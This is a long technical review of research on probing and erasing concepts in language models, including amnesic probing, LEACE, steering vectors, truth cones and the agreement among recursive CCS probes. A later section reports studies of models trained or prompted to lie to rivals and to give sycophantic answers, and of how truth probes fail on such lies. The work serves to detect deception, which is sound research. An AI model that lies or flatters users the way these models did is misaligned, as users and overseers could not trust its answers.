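In the best-known experiment of this kind, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020, *Amnesic Probing*) tested whether BERT, a language model, uses grammatical properties such as part of speech when it predicts a word from the text on both sides. They used INLP to remove a property from the vector that BERT's last layer computes for each word, then passed the edited vector to the part of the model that predicts the word. If BERT relies on the property at that point, its predictions should get worse.

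Almost any edit does some damage, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. First, they removed the same number of random directions to see how much of the damage came from deleting dimensions in general. Second, they restored the deleted property by attaching a short code for the correct label to each edited vector and retraining the prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the loss.

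In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it started at 94% accuracy.

| Property removed | Directions | Probe accuracy before (always guessing the commonest label) | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | After giving labels back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76% (11%) | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 90% (13%) | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
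| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92% (32%) | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 94% (86%) | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% (59%) | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83% (59%) | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Parts of speech (12 categories) and phrase boundaries show the clearest contrast. A probe can detect both, but removing part of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing phrase boundaries did not lower it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words to be predicted and edited one layer at a time, phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers.

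Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (rank correlation of magnitude about 0.09, p = 0.87). This evidence is weaker than it looks because, with six data points, only a correlation of about 0.89 or more would have been statistically significant, and because the number of directions removed varied from 22 to 738. The phrase boundaries are a better reason to doubt that the model uses every property a probe can read.

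With the words hidden and information about the 12 parts of speech removed, BERT's accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT often put a noun or verb where a function word belonged, for example "rotate" instead of "and". A model that could no longer use part of speech to predict words would make this kind of mistake. A similar check for truth would test whether the edited model gives wrong answers in otherwise normal sentences.

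A model can also rebuild what an edit removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. When they removed it from a layer in the second half, the probes were 17 to 46 points less accurate. An edit to a single early layer can leave the output unchanged even if the model depends on the property, because later layers can recover it from the rest of the text.

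### How much of the damage was collateral?

BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves little information of any kind. Elazar and colleagues acknowledged that INLP's classifiers can use any feature that happens to correlate with the labels. Later researchers therefore repeated the experiment with methods that remove less.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared INLP, mean projection and LEACE on the properties that had mattered most. INLP needed hundreds of directions, while the other two methods needed one per label.

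| Property | Method | Directions | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
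| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases. For the 45 parts of speech, this contradicts the original result. With mean projection and LEACE, removing the property always did more damage than random removal. This supports the original claim that BERT uses grammar to predict words, but the effect looks much smaller. Removing the 12 parts of speech caused a drop of 32 points in the original experiment, 21 in the INLP rerun, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Each figure comes from a single run, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say the repeat runs they tried gave similar results.

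INLP probably failed against the random control because the comparison matched the number of directions removed rather than the number of dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has at most 768 independent directions, so removing 779 random ones deletes everything. The remaining accuracy of 4.67% is exactly what Elazar and colleagues got in a test where they removed 820 directions, and is presumably what BERT scores by making the same guess every time. INLP's directions overlap, so removing them deletes fewer dimensions. In a version of the test with hidden words, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed 738 INLP directions but only 425 independent dimensions. A fair control would delete the same number of dimensions as INLP.

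The choice of removal method also affects where in the model a property seems to matter. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left the property partly readable, while their own method, LEACE, deleted 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11.

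Because LEACE removes so little, Belrose and colleagues could also apply it at every layer of a model, which prevents later layers from rebuilding the property in linear form. They measured how many bits the model needed to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. For LLaMA-30B, removing part of speech at every layer raised this from 0.62 to 1.96, while removing random directions left it at 0.62. For Pythia-12B, removing part of speech raised it from 0.62 to 3.20. That is worse than the 2.66 bits needed by a predictor that uses only token frequencies and ignores context, which suggests that the edit disrupted more than grammar.

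Truth would be easier to test in this respect. It has only two values, so mean projection and LEACE each remove a single dimension.

### Removing one direction is not a test of need

Many researchers project out a single probe direction instead of running the long removal loop. They conclude that the model needs the information if its performance drops, or doesn't need it if performance stays the same. Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that neither conclusion follows unless the information is gone, and that training a new probe after the removal is enough to check this.

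Jiang mainly used small models with four layers and activations of 128 numbers, trained from scratch on three formal tasks. The tasks were deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones so far (parity), tracking a series of permutations of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang tested five model designs on each task, with four training runs for each combination of design and task, for a total of 60 cases. In 58 of them, a probe newly trained after Jiang removed one direction was within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

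The effect on the models' performance varied much more. On the bracket task, removing one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by close to a third, even though a new probe could still recover the nesting depth perfectly. On the other two tasks, the reduction was at most 4.9%. Jiang explains both results with a label stored in two coordinates, much like the table at the start of this section, where the model's performance depends on whether it uses the deleted coordinate.

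Recursive CCS includes the same check, since each round trains a new probe without the directions already found. Roger's later probes stayed accurate. So if removing the CCS direction from UnifiedQA left its answers unchanged, the model could still be using information about truth from other directions.

Jiang then used INLP to remove as much of the information as possible while the model was running. The table gives averages for some of the models. The last two columns show how much of its above-chance accuracy each model lost on its task.

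| Task and model | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy afterwards (chance) | Loss from INLP | Loss from random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 66% (50%) | 95% | 0.1% |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 52% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 86% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18% (17%) | 98% | 2% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 31% (9%) | 93% | 59% |
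| Parity, pretrained Pythia-160M | 140 | 54% (50%) | 71% | 2% |
| Parity, pretrained Mamba-130M | 255 | 64% (50%) | 89% | 1% |

For parity and permutations, removing the directions found by INLP eliminated 78–98% of the small models' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and design, while removing random directions eliminated at most 4%. Directions that had looked irrelevant individually were therefore important together. The bracket results are harder to interpret because removing 100 random directions out of 128 also greatly reduces accuracy. When only 32 directions were removed, the transformer lost 83% with INLP and 4% with random removal.

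However, some of these results don't meet Jiang's standard. After 100 rounds on the LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time), a new probe still recognised parity with 86% accuracy, but the model had lost nearly all its ability to do the task. The loss therefore shows that the model depends on the deleted directions, but not that it needs every linear trace of parity. The pretrained models, which Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks, have the same problem. INLP could remove up to 256 of their 768 dimensions, but a new probe's accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs.

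After 23 rounds of INLP on a small Mamba model, a new probe for parity was only 51% accurate, but the model still solved the task. The model may have stored parity in a nonlinear form, or recovered it after the edited layer. Even a complete linear erasure can therefore miss information that a model uses.

Jiang also found that the layer where a probe is most accurate is a poor guide to where an edit has the most effect. In Pythia-160M, the probe for bracket depth was most accurate at layer 11 (98.8%), but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7, with a drop of 30 percentage points. The last layer, which Roger used for GPT-J, is especially poorly suited to testing the effect of an edit because no later layer can use the information the probe detects, and the activation affects only the prediction of the next token.

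### Perpendicular vectors that have the same effect

Instead of removing a direction, a researcher can steer the model by adding a vector to its activations and see how the output changes. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, 2024) reports a result much like Roger's, but with far more directions. Jacob G-W started with a vector that made a small chat model, Qwen1.5-1.8B, respond to ordinary requests with computer code. He then trained a new vector that was perpendicular to the first but produced similar activations eight layers later, then another perpendicular to both, and so on. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code.

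The new vectors had to be about 20 units long, compared with 7 for the original. When Jacob G-W shortened them to 7, they stopped working. This fits the idea that each vector contains a small amount of one shared "code" direction. For 800 perpendicular vectors of length 20, the squared components along any single direction add up to at most 20² = 400, or 0.5 per vector on average, so a typical component could be about 0.7. The original vector, with a length of 7, would have the same component if its cosine with the shared direction were only 0.1. Averages of the new vectors also produced code after rescaling, as one would expect if the vectors shared a component.

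Alternatively, such long vectors may push the model into a state that it never reaches in normal use. The 800 vectors would then be different ways to force the behaviour rather than different ways the model represents code. Either way, the training aimed to make the vectors produce the same activations eight layers later. Directions that are perpendicular at one layer can have nearly the same effect at a later one, so Roger's twenty directions could also lead to a single computation in a later layer.

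### Truth cones

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for several perpendicular directions that control whether a model calls a statement true. They gave models simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, and asked for a yes or no. They trained each set of directions to meet three goals:

- adding a direction to the activations for a false statement should change the answer from no to yes;
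- projecting it out for a true statement should change the answer from yes to no;
- neither edit should do much to the model's responses to unrelated instructions.

A set of such directions defines a cone, which contains every mixture of them with weights of zero or more. Yu and colleagues drew 64 random mixtures from each cone and projected them out of the activations at all layers and tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that became wrong. The first column gives the result for the mean-difference direction alone.

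| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

In the three larger models, mixtures of up to five directions almost always changed the answer. Yu and colleagues conclude that the directions controlling truthfulness form a cone of at least five dimensions. But the rates are for mixtures, not individual directions. A typical random mixture of five directions has a cosine of about 0.4 with each of them, so the mixture could still change the answer if one of the five had little effect.

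A more serious problem is that the directions may control whether the model says "yes" rather than whether it treats a statement as true. All the training examples pushed answers towards yes on false statements and towards no on true ones. A direction that made the model more likely to agree would meet both goals. Projecting it out could also make the model say no to everything, which would score 100% in the table because the test counts only true statements. Yu and colleagues got similar results with "true" and "false" as the answers, but this doesn't separate truth from agreement either. They could test the difference by asking the model to say yes when a statement is *false*.

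The directions may also be useless as probes. In Gemma-2-9B, all but the first had a cosine of only about 10⁻⁹ with the mean-difference direction. For random directions in a space with that many dimensions, the cosine would typically be about 0.02 away from zero, so the training procedure probably forced these directions to be perpendicular to the mean difference. At the layer where Yu and colleagues computed the mean difference, true and false statements have the same average score along a perpendicular direction. A direction can therefore steer a model's answers without being good at separating true statements from false ones, and the reverse is also possible.

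### Testing the recursive CCS directions

Nobody appears to have published such a test for the directions that recursive CCS finds. Roger's probes read the activation after the text already contains "Yes" or "No", so editing that activation can't change the answer. A researcher would have to edit activations from before the model answers, and would first need to check that the probes are still accurate there. In UnifiedQA, the decoder can read the encoder's activations for every token, so editing only the last token's activation might leave the information available in the others.

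The test could start by projecting out each of the twenty directions separately, then all of them together. Random directions are a fair control only if the activations vary about as much along them as along the probe directions. Jiang matched them this way and found that removing a matched random direction still did almost no harm. After each edit, training a new probe with labels would show how much information was left. Removing the mean-difference direction would be a useful comparison because it should leave very little.

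If removing one direction changed many answers and removing the others changed few, the model would probably be using that direction, or one close to it, to represent truth. If answers changed only when all the directions were removed together, the directions would either be backups for each other or each carry a small part of the information the model uses. If no removal changed the answers, the result would be harder to interpret, unless the new probe's accuracy had also fallen to chance.

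A test might give a clear result and still identify the wrong direction. Suppose one direction represents what the model believes, another represents what people would say, and training has taught the model to give the answer that people expect. Its answers would change only when the direction for human opinion was removed, so a test based on ordinary answers would favour that direction over the one for the model's beliefs.

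A better test would measure something that depends on the model's beliefs, such as whether it can solve problems that require a fact most people get wrong. If removing a direction made the model fail at these problems but not at similar ones that involve no common misconception, that would be better evidence that the direction carries what the model believes.

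## Do the perpendicular probes give the same answers?

Collin Burns accepted that the twenty directions in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* were perpendicular and accurate, but doubted that they were twenty different features. In a comment on the post, Burns wrote that if they all produce "roughly the same clustering into true and false", they are equivalent for practical purposes. On this view, the search found the same candidate for the model's beliefs twenty times, because many perpendicular probes can accurately separate the same two clusters when the clusters are far enough apart.

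Roger read the result as a warning that ordinary CCS, which finds only one of these directions, may miss information about the model's beliefs. Roger added in a footnote that mixtures of two of the probes also have high accuracy and low loss, once their length and constant are adjusted. These mixtures give the same answers again if Burns is right, but some may be new candidates if the probes differ.

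The angle between two probes doesn't determine how often they give the same answer, and neither Burns nor Roger reported how often they do.

### How different can the errors be?

The published accuracies rule out independent errors among the probes, by a rough calculation that neither Burns nor Roger made. Suppose that twenty probes are each right 91% of the time and that the noise in their scores is bell-shaped. Each probe's mean score then lies 1.34 standard deviations on the correct side of the threshold, because Φ(1.34) = 0.91. If the errors were independent, averaging the twenty scores would divide the noise by √20 ≈ 4.47. The distance from the threshold would grow to 1.34 × 4.47 ≈ 6.0 standard deviations, and the averaged probe would make about one error in a billion questions. Even a majority vote, with ties broken at random, would make only about 1.5 errors in a million.

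Real probes on these activations are far less accurate than that. An average of linear probes is also a linear probe, so a probe trained with labels should do roughly as well or better. Roger charted the accuracy of such labelled probes and included only datasets where it reached 90%. Burns, apparently reading from the charts, put CCS at about 95% on datasets where random directions did best. Burns and colleagues had reported an average of 89.8% for labelled probes on UnifiedQA across all ten of their datasets, including harder ones that Roger left out. If the best linear probe is around 95% accurate, it makes about one error in twenty, which is fifty million times the rate that independent errors would give. The twenty probes must therefore make many of the same mistakes.

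A reader of Roger's post argued that perpendicular probes use roughly uncorrelated information, so an ensemble of all twenty should be substantially better than the best one alone. Roger replied that a linear ensemble should never beat a single probe trained by logistic regression, because training would otherwise have found the combined probe. Someone then pointed out that an ensemble often does better on test questions because averaging cancels uncorrelated errors. That is a fair point, since a labelled probe with 1,024 weights can easily overfit, and an average of twenty probes might beat it slightly. But overfitting can hardly explain the gap between one error in twenty and one in a billion. Roger invited the reader to run the experiment, but nobody in the discussion reported doing so.

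The calculation can also show how much the probes must have in common. If the noise in any two probes' scores has correlation r, averaging n probes multiplies the distance from the threshold by

√( n / (1 + (n − 1)r) )

For twenty probes, this is √20 when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. If no linear probe exceeds 95% accuracy (1.64 standard deviations), r must be at least 0.65. The table gives the smallest possible r for several accuracy ceilings.

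| Accuracy of the best linear probe | Smallest r | Two probes both wrong | Two probes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost perfect (independent errors) | 0 | 0.8% | 84% |
| 98% | 0.40 | 2.3% | 87% |
| 95% | 0.65 | 3.7% | 89% |
| 93% | 0.82 | 5.1% | 92% |
| 91% (identical answers) | 1 | 9.0% | 100% |

With a ceiling of 95%, two probes share at least 41% of their errors, but they could still disagree on more than 10% of questions. The overlap would be larger if the shared errors were concentrated on a few questions. For example, if every probe got the same 5% of questions wrong and the remaining errors were independent, two probes would share 57% of their errors and agree on 92% of questions. The ceiling is therefore strong evidence against Roger's description, "completely different information", but the probes could still disagree in ways that matter.

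Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that doesn't require bell-shaped noise. If two probes have the same error rate p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

They apply it to false claims that two models both accept, but the algebra holds for errors of any kind. If each probe has accuracy p, the two disagree on a fraction 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) of questions, or 16.4% × (1 − ρ) at 91% accuracy. Here ρ is the correlation between whether one probe is right and whether the other is, so it is lower than r, the correlation between their scores. An r of 0.65 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.35.

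In tests on 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of about 0.28 between truth probes that read two different models. If the errors of Roger's probes were equally correlated, the probes would disagree on about 12% of questions. Probes that read the same activations in the same model presumably share more errors.

### Perpendicular directions with correlated scores

Perpendicular probes can make the same mistakes because the correlation between their scores depends on how the activations vary, as well as on the angle between them. For example, w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) are perpendicular. If the two coordinates of the activations are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 3 and 1, the covariance of the two scores is 9 − 1 = 8 and each score has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10, so the correlation is 0.8. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*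 (2025) makes the same point about subspaces, which can be nearly perpendicular and still give correlated projections because activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

Ying and colleagues measured how much this matters for truth probes. They used a version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary more:

wᵀΣv / √( (wᵀΣw)(vᵀΣv) )

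Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, so the result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. In Llama-3.3-70B, the activations have 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimension below 100. The weighted similarity predicted how well a probe trained on one dataset would work on another with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. Recursive CCS controls only the ordinary cosine. Computing the weighted version for Roger's twenty directions would be quick, but the result could change with the test questions, because Σ depends on them.

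Farquhar and colleagues came closest to measuring agreement directly. They counted how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer, and in every case the two agreed more often than expected from methods with the same accuracies but independent errors. PCA ignores consistency, so they took this as a sign that the consistency term in CCS contributes little. The result also fits Burns's view, since Fry and colleagues found that CCS and PCA directions can be almost perpendicular, although in different models. But the comparison is between two different methods, and some questions are harder than others, which alone would raise agreement above what independent errors would produce.

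Burns and colleagues earlier suggested that CCS finds a "functionally similar direction" on different training sets, noting that probes trained on film reviews and on encyclopedia topics had similar accuracy on other datasets. But similar accuracy is weak evidence of similar answers, because two probes that are each 91% accurate can disagree on up to 18% of questions.

### Agreement that ends with the word "not"

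Even perfect agreement on the test questions might not extend to other questions. In Roger's two-point example, probes on the two coordinates always agree. But if the first coordinate represented truth and the second represented truth with the sign reversed for negated statements, the probes would disagree on negated statements.

| Statement | Truth | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
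| The Sun is a star | True | 1 | 1 |
| The Sun is a planet | False | −1 | −1 |
| The Sun is not a planet | True | 1 | −1 |
| The Sun is not a star | False | −1 | 1 |

The two probes give the same answer to every affirmative statement and opposite answers to every negated one, so a test with only affirmative statements could not distinguish them.

Something similar happens in real models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, which extends 2024 work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, measured the effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones, so it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. A direction that combined both kinds of statement scored 0.954 on the negated ones.

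According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the problem depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, they sorted negated sentences almost exactly backwards. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds well. Roger's probes on UnifiedQA read the last layer of the encoder, where this error may already have disappeared, but nobody seems to have tested them on negated sentences.

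Other transfer failures persist in later layers. At layer 25 of the same Llama model, a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the information was present at that layer. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Putting "Is the following correct?" in front of simple factual statements also changed the truth directions, which were almost perpendicular to those found without it.

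These experiments suggest where to look for disagreements among Roger's twenty probes that ordinary test questions would miss. But they test one probe at a time, so they don't show that the twenty would fail in different ways.

### When some probes follow a character

A low CCS loss doesn't rule out such disagreements. Farquhar and colleagues proved, using their symmetric version of the loss, that for any probe and any list of yes-no answers, another probe has exactly the same loss and gives the listed answers. The second probe keeps the first probe's probabilities on questions where the first already gives the listed answer, and replaces each p with 1 − p on the others. Two probes can therefore have the same loss on every question and agree on every test question, but disagree on all the rest. Like their zero-loss proof, this shows only that such a probe exists.

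In one of their experiments, training did find probes that diverged in this way. The task was to choose which of two topics a short text was about. The prompt began with examples answered by a character called Alice, who answered correctly except when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies, and the prompt did not include Alice's answers to them.

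Farquhar and colleagues trained CCS probes from 50 random starts on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give, while others predicted the real topic. The probes did relatively well on the other topics, so a researcher who compared them only on films and animals could easily have judged them equivalent.

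Ordinary CCS produced both kinds of probe, in runs that differed only in their random start. A recursive search could plausibly find one kind in the first round and the other in a later round. But the effect does not always occur. On Chinchilla, PCA and k-means clustering mostly identified the real topic. On T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the probes were accurate for both companies and other topics.

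An unrelated word can also distract the probes. When Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review prompt, a substantial number of CCS runs sorted the reviews perfectly by that word. Other runs did not, so probes from the same search again gave different answers. Farquhar and colleagues also caution against assuming that a probe detects Alice's beliefs just because it predicts her answers. In the experiment where the prompt stated her opinion outright, the probe could have been detecting only whether two sentiment words matched.

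### Truthful contexts and lies

Probes can also give different answers when a model has learned to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this with a game. The prompt contains a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival. The true value and the expected answer are always opposite with rivals but always the same with allies, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be tracking either one.

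Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000, though it had about twice as many training examples.

A second comparison is more relevant to Burns's objection. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to play the same game and compared two probes trained only on conversations with allies. One probe used the prompt under test and the other used a different prompt. Both were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies, so they agreed on all of them. When both were tested on the same set of conversations with rivals, their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986.

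The main limitation is that the prompt states the secret value, so the successful probe may be detecting a copy of that value rather than something the model computed. Jayabahu also tested a version in which the model had to infer the value by comparing two quantities, but no model lied reliably there.

Ying and colleagues found a similar failure with a more natural kind of lie. They asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again as a user who claimed expertise and had already chosen an answer. They counted a response as a sycophantic lie if the model changed its answer to match the user's. Probes trained on facts, definitions, logic, fiction or ethics worked well across those domains but had an AUROC of about 0.55 on the sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the data did well on every domain and on the sycophantic lies. Tests on the original five domains alone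 would have shown little difference between that probe and the narrower ones.

Repeating Roger's search on middle layers might find probes that agree more widely. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), models learned to give false answers in some contexts, and probes from their middle layers generalised well from truthful contexts to untruthful ones, whether trained with or without labels. Jayabahu likewise found that probes trained on conversations with allies often read the true value correctly in middle layers and reversed only in later layers.

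### The missing agreement table

A table of pairwise agreement would test Burns's objection directly. For each of the 190 pairs among the twenty probes, it would show how often the two probes give the same answer, first on new questions from the training datasets and then on other kinds of questions. Good choices would be negated statements, prompts that contain a character's opinion, and contexts in which the model has learned to answer falsely.

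The researcher would have to choose each probe's sign once, on the ordinary questions, and keep it for all the other sets. Choosing the better sign again for each new set would make a reversed probe look accurate and hide the disagreement. Training a probe with labels on each set would also help. If even that probe were close to chance accuracy, disagreement among the twenty would be weak evidence about truth, because the activations might not contain the answers in linear form.

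The agreement rates need a baseline because accurate probes often agree even when their errors are independent. Two such probes with 91% accuracy would agree on 84% of questions. With 1,000 independent questions, the standard error is about one percentage point, so even the 89% minimum for a 95% ceiling would be easy to distinguish from 84%. Repeating the first round from different random starts would provide a second baseline by showing how much disagreement comes from training alone.

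If the later probes agreed with the first probe about as often as the first probe's reruns did, on every kind of question, Burns could reasonably count them as one candidate. If they agreed on ordinary questions but disagreed on negated statements or lies, Roger's concern about choosing between them would be justified. The probes might also fall into a few groups, where probes in the same group agree closely and probes in different groups often disagree. The twenty directions would then reduce to a short list much like the one Burns expected.

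## How many trusted labels would it take to choose among the candidates?

Nobody has measured how often the twenty probes agree, but a researcher can work out how many trusted labels it would take to choose among them under different assumptions. A trusted label is an answer the researcher has good reason to think is right. Burns expected one to three bits of information to be enough to pick out a model's beliefs, while Roger argued that recursive CCS leaves at least 20 bits to find. This is roughly the difference between needing a hundred labels and needing a few hundred. Either number is easy to collect for questions that people can answer, but labels are harder to get for the questions on which the candidates differ.

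### How many candidates are there?

If the candidates are only the twenty probes, choosing one takes log₂20, or about 4.3 bits. Finding its sign takes one more bit, for a total of about 5.3. If Burns is right that all twenty give nearly the same answers, there is only one candidate, and one bit is enough to find its sign.

Roger's larger figure in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* comes from combining probes. Sums of good probes are often good probes, so each of the twenty can be included or left out. That gives 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, so specifying one takes 20 bits. Roger mentions the supporting experiments, on mixtures of two probes, only in a footnote and doesn't show the results. The argument also depends on larger mixtures being good probes, which is plausible because averaging accurate probes usually cancels some of their errors.

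The number 20 depends on when Roger stopped the search. If the probes stayed accurate for 100 rounds, the same argument would give 100 bits.

The weights in a mixture can also be continuous rather than just 0 or 1. The candidates then form a 20-dimensional family, and the number of bits needed to specify one depends on the precision required. Krishnamurthy (2017) points out in *Lecture 3*, from his machine learning course notes, that a computer storing d weights at 64 bits each can represent only 2⁶⁴ᵈ classifiers. Twenty weights take 1,280 bits at that precision, or 160 bits at 8 bits each.

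Most of those bits distinguish between directions that give the same answers. Counting sets of answers makes more sense. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this for classifiers trained on ambiguous data, treating two classifiers as equivalent if they give the same answer to every question of interest. By a standard counting formula, mixtures of twenty linear probes can produce at most about 2¹³³ different sets of answers to 1,000 yes-no questions, however precise the weights are, and most of those sets would be inaccurate.

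Roger's million sums probably agree on most questions too. The earlier calculation with bell-shaped noise implies that if no linear probe is more than 95% accurate, the noise in any two of the twenty probes' scores has a correlation of at least 0.65. At that correlation, two sums of ten probes each, sharing five, would disagree on only about 2% of questions. The 20 bits would then mostly distinguish between nearly identical sets of answers, at least on questions like Roger's.

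### From bits to labels

Lampert, in *Lecture 7*, another set of course notes, proves a standard bound for a finite set of candidates that includes a perfect one. The researcher labels m random questions and keeps any candidate that answers all of them correctly. The number of labels needed is

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of candidates, ε is the largest acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable risk of ending up with a worse candidate. The proof has three steps:

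1. A candidate with an error rate above ε answers m random questions correctly with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most |H| such candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm).
3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

For 5% error and 95% confidence, the bound is about 120 labels for twenty candidates and about 340 labels for 2²⁰ candidates. Each additional bit adds about 14 labels, so going from Burns's three bits to Roger's 20 adds about 240.

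Candidates that differ more are easier to tell apart. Lampert shows that if every wrong candidate is wrong on half the questions, nine labels are enough to choose among twenty. Roger's probes can't differ that much, because two probes with 91% accuracy disagree on at most 18% of questions. The sign is the easiest to choose, because a probe and its reverse disagree on every question. One label determines the sign of a perfect probe. For a probe with 91% accuracy, the sign that matches at least two of three random labels is right about 98% of the time.

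### When no candidate is perfect

Roger's first probe on UnifiedQA was 92% accurate. A probe that good would answer 120 random questions without a mistake only about once in 22,000 attempts, so Lampert's procedure would almost certainly discard every candidate. The researcher has to keep the candidate with the fewest mistakes instead. Both sets of notes give the same bound for this:

m = 2(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

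ε is how far the chosen candidate's accuracy may fall below the best candidate's. The table uses 5% for both ε and δ.

| Candidate set | Bits | Labels if one candidate is perfect | Labels if none is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty probes, signs known | 4.3 | 120 | 5,300 |
| Twenty probes, signs unknown | 5.3 | 130 | 5,900 |
| All sums of the twenty | 20 | 340 | 14,000 |
| Mixtures with 8-bit weights | 160 | 2,300 | 92,000 |
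| Mixtures with 64-bit weights | 1,280 | 17,800 | 713,000 |

These figures are upper limits, and fewer labels are often enough. But the guarantee in the last column is weak, because the twenty probes on UnifiedQA had similar accuracies and one picked at random might well be within five points of the best.

Reliably finding the most accurate probe takes many more labels. Lee and colleagues give a bound that depends on the accuracy gap between the best and second-best candidates. For twenty candidates and a gap of one percentage point, the bound is about 134,000 labels. Testing two probes on the same questions takes fewer. If the probes disagree on 12% of questions and differ in accuracy by one percentage point, labeling about 3,200 randomly chosen questions gives a 95% chance of picking the better one.

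The most accurate probe may not be the one that reads the model's beliefs. If the model believes something false, a probe that reads its beliefs correctly will not match a correct label. And if the people providing the labels share a misconception, a probe for human opinion will match their labels better than a probe for the truth. Collecting more labels from the same people would then make choosing the wrong probe more likely.

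The right candidate may also be missing from the set. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a test designed to show this failure. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. Given only the instruction to judge which poem was better, their label-free method was no more accurate than guessing. A few labels would help a researcher choose the sun rule only if the search had included it among the candidates.

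### Choosing the disputed questions

A labelled question helps to choose between two candidates only if they answer it differently. If they disagree on 2% of questions and the questions to label are chosen at random, it takes 50 labels on average to find a useful one, and 149 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

An approach that needs fewer labels is to run all the candidates on unlabelled questions first and label only the questions on which they disagree. If one candidate is perfect and every chosen question divides the remaining candidates evenly, each label halves the set. Five labels are then enough for 20 candidates, and 20 labels are enough for a million.

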